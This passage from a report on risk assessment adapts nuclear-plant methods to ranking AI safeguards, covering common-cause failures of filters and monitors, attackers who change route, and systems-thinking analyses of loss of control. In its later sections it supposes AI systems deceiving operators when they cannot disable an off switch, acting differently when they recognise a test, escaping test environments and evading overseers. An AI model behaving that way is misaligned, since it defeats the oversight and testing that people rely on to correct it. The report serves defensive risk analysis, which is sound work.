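For the boiling-water reactor, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) found that transients dominated almost every category of radioactive release. Operators could expect about ten shutdowns a year. The chance that the plant would fail to remove the heat after any one shutdown was only 1.6 in a million, but with ten shutdowns the yearly probability was roughly 2 in 100,000. Failure to shut the reactor down quickly enough added about 1 in 100,000. Core melts caused by a loss of coolant had a probability below 1 in a million in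 every release category.

A dramatic pipe break contributed less to the risk than a common shutdown followed by a rare failure of the heat-removal systems. An engineer could reduce the risk by preventing some of the shutdowns or making the heat-removal systems more reliable, whichever is easier.

The order was different for the pressurised-water reactor, where transients were significant but not dominant. An important pathway began with a loss of power from the grid, and the study multiplied three numbers to estimate it:

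0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year.

The first number is the yearly probability of losing grid power, the second is the probability that the backup water supply fails, and the third is the probability that power doesn't return within about an hour. The backup supply was almost four times as likely to fail without grid power as with it. Much of the difference arose because two reactors shared an emergency diesel generator, which left one of them without power for some of its pumps. If a separate generator restored the backup supply to its normal reliability, the pathway's probability would fall by about 73%. The calculation therefore identifies a specific improvement, whereas a high score for "backup water supply" would only have identified the system to examine. By then the licensing authorities were already discouraging shared generators.

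A smaller contributor can also deserve early attention if it is easy to reduce. After a serious cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant, the study estimated that fires might add about 20% to the probability of a core melt from all other causes. It said that "rather straightforward measures", which other plants might already have, could significantly reduce this risk. Those measures might have reduced more risk per dollar than an expensive improvement to a larger contributor.

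The study's new priorities were not accepted quickly. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history, explains that the executive summary had presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the limited data could support. An outside review committee, set up in 1977, praised the method, but the commission disavowed the summary. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island then restored the study's reputation. It began with a transient, and coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, so it was closer to the kinds of event the study had emphasised than to the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

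### How nuclear plants use importance measures

US nuclear plant owners can use importance measures to decide how to treat their equipment. A 2004 rule, known as 50.69, allows them to sort equipment by safety significance and relax special requirements, such as extra testing and documentation, for the least significant items. Under the industry's guide, a component is potentially significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. A panel of experts reviews the results and makes the final decision.

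These cut-offs suit a model with thousands of components. In the five-component AI example, every component has a Fussell-Vesely importance of at least 0.29, so all five would count as significant and the cut-offs would not separate them. An AI developer could use the same procedure but would need to set its own cut-offs.

Low scores can also be misleading when an owner relaxes the requirements for many components together. Suppose 100 components each have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.004, just below the cut-off, and lie on separate pathways. Total risk would rise by 0.8% if one started failing three times as often, but by 80% if they all did. The rule therefore requires evidence that any increase in risk from the relaxed requirements would be small. One check in the guide is to raise the failure rates of all the low-ranked equipment at once and recalculate the total risk.

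Another rule requires plant owners to assess and manage the increase in risk before they take equipment out of service for maintenance. That increase depends on which equipment is out at the same time. In the AI example, losing the filter and monitoring together raises the yearly risk by 0.380, while the increases from losing each one alone add up to 0.200. If each needs a week of repairs and the risk is spread evenly over the year, repairing them in separate weeks adds about 0.0038 to the year's risk, compared with about 0.0073 for repairing both in the same week. The developer can therefore roughly halve the added risk by changing the schedule, without buying anything.

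Some decisions don't depend on such calculations. Touzet and colleagues compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors, and found that all of them combine probabilistic assessments with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. An organisation can set some requirements regardless of the ranking, then choose the best configuration that meets them. For example, an AI developer might decide never to offer its most capable model without a filter, even if it estimated that strong monitoring would be enough.

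### Safeguards against AI-enabled biological attacks

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) compared combinations of conditions in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

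The institute also asked about requiring suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their orders, and about developers keeping the most capable models proprietary and protecting them against attempts to bypass their safeguards. With both measures in place, the median estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI had added. However, a difference between medians is only a rough guide to what any one expert believed.

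A government that could adopt only one of the two safeguards would need to know how they overlap, because the same combined figure is consistent with different results for each alone. If both block the same pathway equally well, each alone would remove about 71% of the added risk, and dropping one would raise the yearly probability from 0.4% to about 0.65%. If each blocks a different one of two equally large pathways, dropping one would raise it to about 0.95%.

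The study offered guidance to policymakers but did not itself change any controls, and it depends on judgements about an event without close precedent. Its design still suits the decision well, because experts considered the risk with the safeguards in force together, so nobody had to add up separate scores.

Murray and colleagues describe how Halstead and Righetti estimate the effect of AI capabilities on biological risk. Halstead and Righetti start from hypothetical test results, such as a ten-point rise in the percentage of science undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and estimate how much this would raise the probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic. Such a calculation could help a developer decide whether a result is serious enough to need a response, but to choose the response, the developer would also need to estimate how much each safeguard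 reduces that risk.

### Finding where AI makes cyberattacks cheaper

In Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for cyberattacks, mentioned earlier, Rodriguez and colleagues look for resource-intensive steps that AI lets attackers complete with fewer resources. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez's team drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks, and asked experts which steps took enough resources to count as bottlenecks.

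An attack's total cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, while its probability of success is the product of their probabilities. Halving any step's probability therefore halves the total probability, so proportional changes can't rank the steps by probability. They can rank the steps by cost, because halving the cost of an expensive step saves the attacker more than halving the cost of a cheap one. The figures below are invented.

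| Step | Cost without AI | Cost with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Break in | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Spread through the network | $45,000 | $36,000 | $9,000 |
| Encrypt the data | $5,000 | $500 | $4,500 |

AI makes encryption 90% cheaper, but this saves the attacker only $4,500. The 50% saving on breaking in matters much more. A developer could use this result to decide which abilities to test most carefully and where to put its strongest safeguards.

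A company defending its own network might choose differently. Suppose it can divide the network into isolated sections, which would double the attacker's cost of spreading from $36,000 to $72,000. This would add $36,000 to the cost of the attack, while cancelling AI's entire saving on the break-in would add only $20,000. Dividing the network would bring the total back to about $100,000, even though AI had helped less with spreading than with the break-in.

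Cost is also an incomplete measure of risk. Another $36,000 may make a small criminal group give up without deterring a wealthy government. To compare the two controls by expected damage, an analyst would first have to estimate how the extra cost affects the number of attempts. The framework therefore helps developers and defenders set priorities, but they have to decide separately which controls to use.

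### Pathways in developers' safety frameworks

The developers' own frameworks link risk to controls through thresholds, some of which describe a bottleneck in an attack. Jackson and colleagues compare the frameworks in force in January 2026. OpenAI's "High" level applied to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Magic, which develops AI for programming, set one threshold at a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker would have to spend to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

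Thresholds like these can trigger changes in safeguards, but they don't compare one pathway with another. A company could find that its model has removed a bottleneck and still not know whether a filter, better account monitoring or help for defenders would reduce the resulting risk most.

Meta's framework came closer to a pathway model. It started from three outcomes: the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical software flaws, and widespread economic damage from scams. For each, it described a threat scenario and the AI capabilities that would make it possible. In the scam scenario, a model would win victims' trust, coordinate messages across several platforms and move the money.

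An analyst could turn that scenario into a risk model by estimating the probability of each step and the damage from a successful scam. She could then compare a control that stops the AI model from building false relationships against one that helps banks block the payments. The bank control would also work against scams that don't use AI, so a company that counted only the risk from its own AI model would undervalue that control.

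## When a ranking misleads: shared failures, adaptation and missing pathways

Most of the rankings so far assume that barriers fail independently, that attackers keep trying the same route after a control blocks it, and that the model includes every important pathway. If any of these assumptions is wrong, two controls can swap places in the ranking. Analysts can partly allow for each problem, usually by adding a component or building another version of the model, and then check whether the ranking changes.

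### When barriers fail together

AI developers often rely on defence in depth, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as creating layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. But an added layer may not be independent of the others. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines a common-cause failure as one in which two or more items fail within a specified time because of a single shared cause. For example, a filter and a monitoring system that run on the same AI model might misread the same kind of request, or one wrong setting might switch both off.

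In the example of the developer whose AI model criminals could misuse or steal, the misuse pathway had a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.020. The 0.5 should be the chance that monitoring misses the criminals when the filter has already failed. In practice, a developer might test monitoring separately and use that result instead. Suppose the 0.5 came from such a test, and half of the filter's failures have a cause that also defeats monitoring. In those cases monitoring always misses the criminals, while in the rest it misses them half the time. The correct figure is then

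0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

and the pathway's probability is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.030. The table shows how much three improvements would lower the total risk under each assumption.

| Improvement | Independent failures | Half of filter failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the filter's failure probability | 0.0100 | 0.0150 |
| Halve the chance that monitoring misses criminals | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
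| Cut the probability of theft by 90% | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |

Better monitoring falls from joint first to last because it helps only with failures the two barriers don't share. The figure for the filter assumes the improvement removes shared and separate failures equally. It would save 0.010 if it removed only separate failures and 0.020 if it removed only shared ones.

The developer could also separate the two barriers, perhaps by running monitoring on a different AI model. This would cut the pathway's risk by 0.010, back to 0.020, even if neither barrier became more reliable on its own. A risk model that assumes the barriers are independent would show no reduction from the same change.

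### The beta-factor model

Engineers most often represent shared failures with the beta-factor model, which Fleming devised. It splits each component's failure rate *λ* into independent failures and common-cause failures that disable the whole group. Beta is the common-cause share:

*β* = common-cause failure rate ÷ *λ*.

The example uses a beta of 50% for the filter, which is severe. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) treats 50% as a "stressed" scenario and gives a usual range of about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values when components share their environment, design or maintenance. But any beta above 28% is enough to change the order, because better monitoring, which saves 0.010 × (1 − *β*), then saves less than the 0.0072 from better protection against theft.

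Even a small beta matters when barriers are very reliable. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the probability *q*cc that a common cause defeats both barriers from the probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ that each fails for its own reasons when there is no common cause. The chance that both fail is

*q*cc + (1 − *q*cc) × *q*₁ × *q*₂.

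If two barriers each fail once in 100 demands and are independent, both fail once in 10,000. With a beta of 5%, *q*cc is 0.0005 and both fail about six times in 10,000. The shared cause accounts for about 85% of these joint failures. Reducing one barrier's separate failures tenfold would lower the probability that both fail by only about 14%.

AI safeguards may share more failures than hardware does. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested AI judges that decide whether an AI agent's proposed action should go ahead. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a beta of roughly 45%. A judge and a set of fixed rules both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. Some actions may have been hard for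 any judge to recognise, and Yang could not separate this from a weakness that the judges share, but the joint failure rate matters to the developer in either case.

Using AI models from different companies may not prevent shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models get more capable. It also describes an experiment in which coding agents using 23 AI models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many versions failed together.

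The evidence on alignment techniques is more theoretical. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) tentatively concludes that many of them share ways of failing, although some overlap less than others. This could change the loss-of-control model's results considerably. On its deception pathway, three barriers have failure probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, so all three fail 13.5% of the time if they are independent. If one weakness instead defeats all of them in 20% of cases, while each barrier's overall failure probability stays the same, all three fail about 25% of the time and the pathway's probability rises from 2.7% to 4.9%. With the greatest possible overlap, it would reach 9.0%. The published failure probabilities don't rule this out, because they describe each barrier separately.

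### Finding shared causes

The best remedy is to identify a shared cause and model it explicitly, as the Reactor Safety Study did with the emergency generator that two reactors shared. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes common-cause events as a way to represent significant dependencies whose mechanisms the fault trees and event trees don't show. Beta therefore covers the shared causes that remain after the analyst has modelled the obvious ones.

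One common way to estimate beta is to score a system on a checklist about its design, installation and operation. An AI developer could ask similar questions about each pair of safeguards, such as whether they share an underlying AI model, training data, computer accounts or a maintenance team. The answers would show which pairs to test together, but nobody has established how to convert those answers into a beta for AI safeguards.

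Incidents can also provide evidence. If an AI agent escapes a test environment, investigators can check whether each barrier failed for its own reason or whether one mistake disabled several. However, escapes alone can't show how strongly the barriers depend on each other, because all of them failed in every escape. If two independent barriers each fail in 100 of 1,000 attempts, both will fail in about ten, and a record of only those ten would make the barriers appear to fail together every time. Developers therefore also need records of near misses, in which at least one barrier worked.

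### Why independent sampling makes the result look too certain

Like barrier failures, errors in estimates can be correlated. An expert who underestimates one AI capability may underestimate several others. The loss-of-control model's interval was so narrow because its inputs were sampled independently, which ignores this correlation.

A pathway might have five probabilities, each typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2 to the power √5, or about 4.7. If all five errors go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 2⁵, or 32.

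Jackson and colleagues expect AI capabilities to be highly correlated across the steps of an attack. For example, an AI model that is useful for creating malware is probably also useful for helping it evade detection. But a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs, and estimating a correlation for each pair would add uncertainty that might defeat the purpose. They see this as a strong reason to use fewer inputs. Analysts can also make several inputs depend on one shared variable, such as the capability of the best AI model available to criminals, so that ten inputs need only ten links.

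### When attackers change route

When a control blocks one method, criminals look for another, whereas equipment such as a pump does not adapt. The control may therefore move some of the risk to another pathway instead of removing it.

Suppose a group's attack has a 5% chance of success with a hosted AI model and a 4% chance with an open-weight model, so the group chooses the hosted one. The developer then improves its safeguards and lowers the chance of success with the hosted model to 1%. A risk model that assumes the group never changes its plans would show an 80% reduction in risk. If the group switches to the open-weight model, its chance of success falls only to 4%, a reduction of 20%. If 30% of such groups can switch, the average chance of success is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%, a reduction of 62%.

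When attackers can choose freely, the risk depends on the most promising route:

*R* = the largest of *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ.

Before the change, the open-weight route would have scored zero for importance because nobody was using it. Afterwards, it carries all the risk from groups that can switch. A control that lowered success on the open-weight route to 1% would not reduce the risk on its own, but together with the hosted model's safeguards it would reduce the risk by the full 80%. Strengthening the weakest link is therefore good advice when an attacker can choose between routes, but is often wrong for barriers along a single pathway.

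Game theory offers a way to calculate the best defence against someone who will respond to it. For example, a company might have one security team and two systems to protect. A successful attack would cost $8 million on system A and $4 million on system B, and the team stops any attack on the system it is guarding. If the team ranked the systems by damage, it would always guard A, but an attacker who knew this would attack B and cost the company $4 million.

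Suppose instead that the team guards A at random on a fraction *g* of days. The attacker knows the fraction but not the schedule, so the expected damage is 8 × (1 − *g*) from attacking A and 4 × *g* from attacking B, in millions of dollars. The company does best when these are equal:

8 × (1 − *g*) = 4 × *g*, so *g* = ⅔.

The expected damage is then about $2.7 million whichever system the attacker chooses. No ranking of the two systems would have led to this better policy, which leaves the more valuable system unguarded a third of the time.

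This calculation assumes that the attacker knows the company's policy and wants to cause as much damage as possible. Real criminals may not know which route is easiest, or may lack the skills to switch. A game-theoretic model needs estimates of attackers' aims, knowledge and costs, which are often harder to obtain than success rates. When those estimates are poor, an analyst can calculate the benefit of each control with no switching and again with complete switching. If the same control ranks first in both cases, the analyst doesn't need to know how many attackers would switch.

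Jackson and colleagues point out that most current AI risk models show a typical attack against a fixed defence, whereas both sides adapt during an attack and from month to month. Standard Bayesian networks don't help much, because their arrows can't form a loop in which attackers and defenders respond to each other. Analysts can add time steps, or simulate many attackers and defenders who follow rules for changing their behaviour (agent-based modelling), but both methods give them more inputs to estimate. They could instead keep the model simple and revise it often, although experts at the workshop doubted that the field has enough resources to keep up.

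An AI system that pursued its own aim could also look for any route its overseers had left open. The loss-of-control model gives each of its six threats a fixed base rate, so in the model, strengthening the barriers against one threat never makes another more likely. But an AI system that couldn't disable its off switch might put more effort into deceiving its operators. Records of past crimes give some idea of how often attackers switch routes, but there is no comparable record for AI systems.

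Test results may also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them. If a model behaves better during tests, the developer will underestimate the failure probabilities of several barriers at once, and repeating the same tests would not reveal the error. Yang's figures need similar caution because no attacker was adapting to the safeguards.

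### Pathways missing from the model

A risk model covers only the pathways its makers thought of and had time to include. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds. They consider these estimates still useful for comparing controls, but less useful for showing that a system is safe enough.

Whether a missing pathway changes a comparison depends on which controls would affect it. In the earlier misuse and theft example, sharing information about criminal groups with the police lowered the risk from each pathway by 35%. This reduced the total risk by 0.0098, slightly less than the 0.0100 from halving the chance that monitoring misses criminals. Suppose the analyst overlooked a pathway in which a dishonest employee gives criminals direct access to the AI model, without the filter or monitoring. If this pathway has a probability of 0.015, the total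 risk is 0.043. Better monitoring still reduces the risk by 0.0100, but sharing information reduces it by 0.0151 if the same 35% reduction applies to the new pathway.

Even a small overlooked pathway can change the ranking. Sharing information overtakes monitoring once the missing risk exceeds about 0.0006, or 2% of the original total. Two controls that don't affect the missing pathway keep their order, because each still reduces risk by the same amount. A close ranking is therefore especially doubtful when one control might also work against pathways outside the model. The analyst can't be sure that it would, since nobody has yet described those pathways.

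### Accidents without a failed component

Some safety researchers argue that the problem goes beyond a few missing pathways, because describing an accident as a chain of failures leaves out cases in which every component works as intended but the components interact badly.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method that treats safety as a problem of control. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts identify the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, such as shutting down an AI agent, they ask what would happen if the controller:

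- didn't take the action when it was needed
- took it when it wasn't needed
- took it at the wrong time
- continued it for too long or stopped too soon

Finally, they look for reasons why each of these could happen.

A chain of failures can miss a safeguard that works but acts too late. Suppose a kill switch works in 99.9% of tests, but 70% of alerts reach the security team only after an AI agent has done the damage. The switch then prevents harm in only about 30% of cases. An analyst who used the test result of 0.001 as the switch's probability of failure on demand would conclude that it needed no improvement. Probabilistic risk assessment can represent the delay, but only if the analyst has noticed it and enters about 0.70 instead. The analyst would then look for ways to speed up the alerts.

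Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose employees use an AI coding agent. They based the company on developers' public documents. In one part of the analysis, they reviewed how those documents assign responsibility for safety. The documents gave someone the authority to expand the agent's use before an audit, but gave nobody the corresponding authority to restrict it. (Companies may have assigned this responsibility internally without publishing it.)

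Another part of the study used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), a way to find how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause harm. The same company policies affected how developers used the agent, what it was allowed to do, how staff reviewed its code, and how they monitored it. Over time, managers might allow more exceptions, remove monitoring rules that had never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers as the amount of code grew. Each decision could be reasonable by itself, but together they would weaken all the safeguards.

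In the misuse example, suppose that loose policies raise the filter's failure probability from 0.10 to 0.20 and the chance that monitoring misses criminals from 0.50 to 0.70. The pathway rises from 0.020 to 0.056. Restoring the filter alone would lower it by 0.028, restoring monitoring alone by 0.016, and restoring the policies by 0.036. But a risk model that lists only the filter and monitoring would not score the policies.

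Carlucci and colleagues also found that safeguards could become less independent through normal use. A human reviewer might read the agent's explanation of its code first and then check whether the code matches it, without considering whether the explanation makes sense. As the agent writes more of the company's tests and documentation, any bias it has could become part of the standard reviewers use to judge its later work.

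They reject quantitative modelling for loss of control because there is no established way to divide it into steps, no catastrophic case to calculate a rate from, and no mature test of whether AI models tend to behave this way. The loss-of-control model's inputs come from weak sources, which supports their view. But a rough model can still show which assumptions determine an answer, so the lack of good data is more a reason to distrust the model's numbers than a reason not to build it.

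The alternative methods don't produce a ranking. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to prioritise the hazards they found because they had no data on how often each might occur. They leave that task to people inside AI companies, who can see incident histories and how much work reviewers handle. Different analysts would also plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it doesn't suit an AI agent that deliberately evades its overseers.

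Barrett and colleagues concede that no technique, including STPA, can guarantee that analysts will find every route to loss of control. They have applied their framework only to simple systems, not to cases such as several AI agents acting together. It makes sense to use these methods to find pathways and shared causes, then use probabilities to compare those with enough evidence.

### Testing whether the order holds

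Analysts usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but they can't do this for catastrophes that have never occurred. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking instead whether a model's results are stable, including whether the order of its most important inputs stays the same when different people supply the estimates.

An analyst can start by ranking the controls separately in every draw of a Monte Carlo simulation. In the misuse and theft example, using the best estimates, halving the chance that monitoring misses criminals reduces risk more (0.0100) than cutting the probability of theft by 90% (0.0072). But when the five inputs vary over the ranges used earlier, with every value in a range equally likely, the monitoring improvement reduces risk more in only 29% of draws. With the earlier alternative distribution for theft, which gives more weight to low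 probabilities, it does so in 69%. The ranking depends on the shape of the theft distribution, which nobody knows, so the developer should treat the two controls as roughly tied or try to learn more about theft.

Even a comparison that holds in every draw can be misleading. The better filter reduces its own failure probability by 60%, and identity checks reduce attempts by 25%. Both work on the same pathway, so the filter always reduces risk more, however large that pathway's risk is. Only these two percentages determine the order, and the simulation never varies them. An analyst should vary the estimated effects of the controls as well as the risks they address.

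It also helps to rank the controls using each expert's estimates separately. Suppose two of three experts think control A would save 0.010 and control B 0.009, while the third thinks A would save 0.001 and B 0.012. On average B saves more, 0.010 against 0.007, although most experts prefer A. B is still the better choice if the developer trusts all three equally and cares about expected savings, but that result depends on the third expert. The developer should find out why that expert expects A to save so little.

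Agreement between estimates is less reassuring when the experts are simulated, because five personas played by the same AI model can share its mistakes, just as two safeguards built on that model can. Jackson and colleagues also warn that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular.

Changing the structure of the model is the hardest test. The next table shows how much three controls save in the original example and in three variants. In the variant with switching, half of the risk that a control removes from one pathway reappears on the other. Sharing information with the police does not have this effect because it is assumed to lead to arrests.

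| Version of the model | Better monitoring | Security for the weights | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0100 | 0.0072 | 0.0098 |
| Half of filter failures also defeat monitoring | 0.0050 | 0.0072 | 0.0133 |
| Attackers switch pathways | 0.0050 | 0.0036 | 0.0098 |
| Extra pathway through a dishonest employee | 0.0100 | 0.0072 | 0.0151 |

Sharing information comes second in the original model but first in the other three, so it looks like the safest choice if the controls cost the same. That conclusion depends on the estimate that sharing information lowers every pathway by 35%. If the true figure is 15%, it doesn't come first in any version.

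Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on the order of controls may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of the totals. Two models could give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the same control first. When their rankings differ, comparing the models shows which structural assumption matters most. But models that all treat barriers as independent would probably produce similar rankings partly because of that shared assumption, so the analyst should choose versions that differ on the assumptions most likely to be wrong.

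A stable ranking can still be wrong, but researchers can check parts of a risk model against evidence even when they can't check its total risk estimate. For instance, they can run a trial that gives only some novice hackers access to an AI model, then compare the difference in success with the figure in the risk model. Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the evidence and confidence behind each assumption. Experts at the workshop generally agreed that new evidence should prompt revisions, not just a fixed schedule. In the misuse and theft example, if a test showed that the filter and monitoring miss the same requests, the developer would have reason to recalculate the ranking before paying for more monitoring staff.
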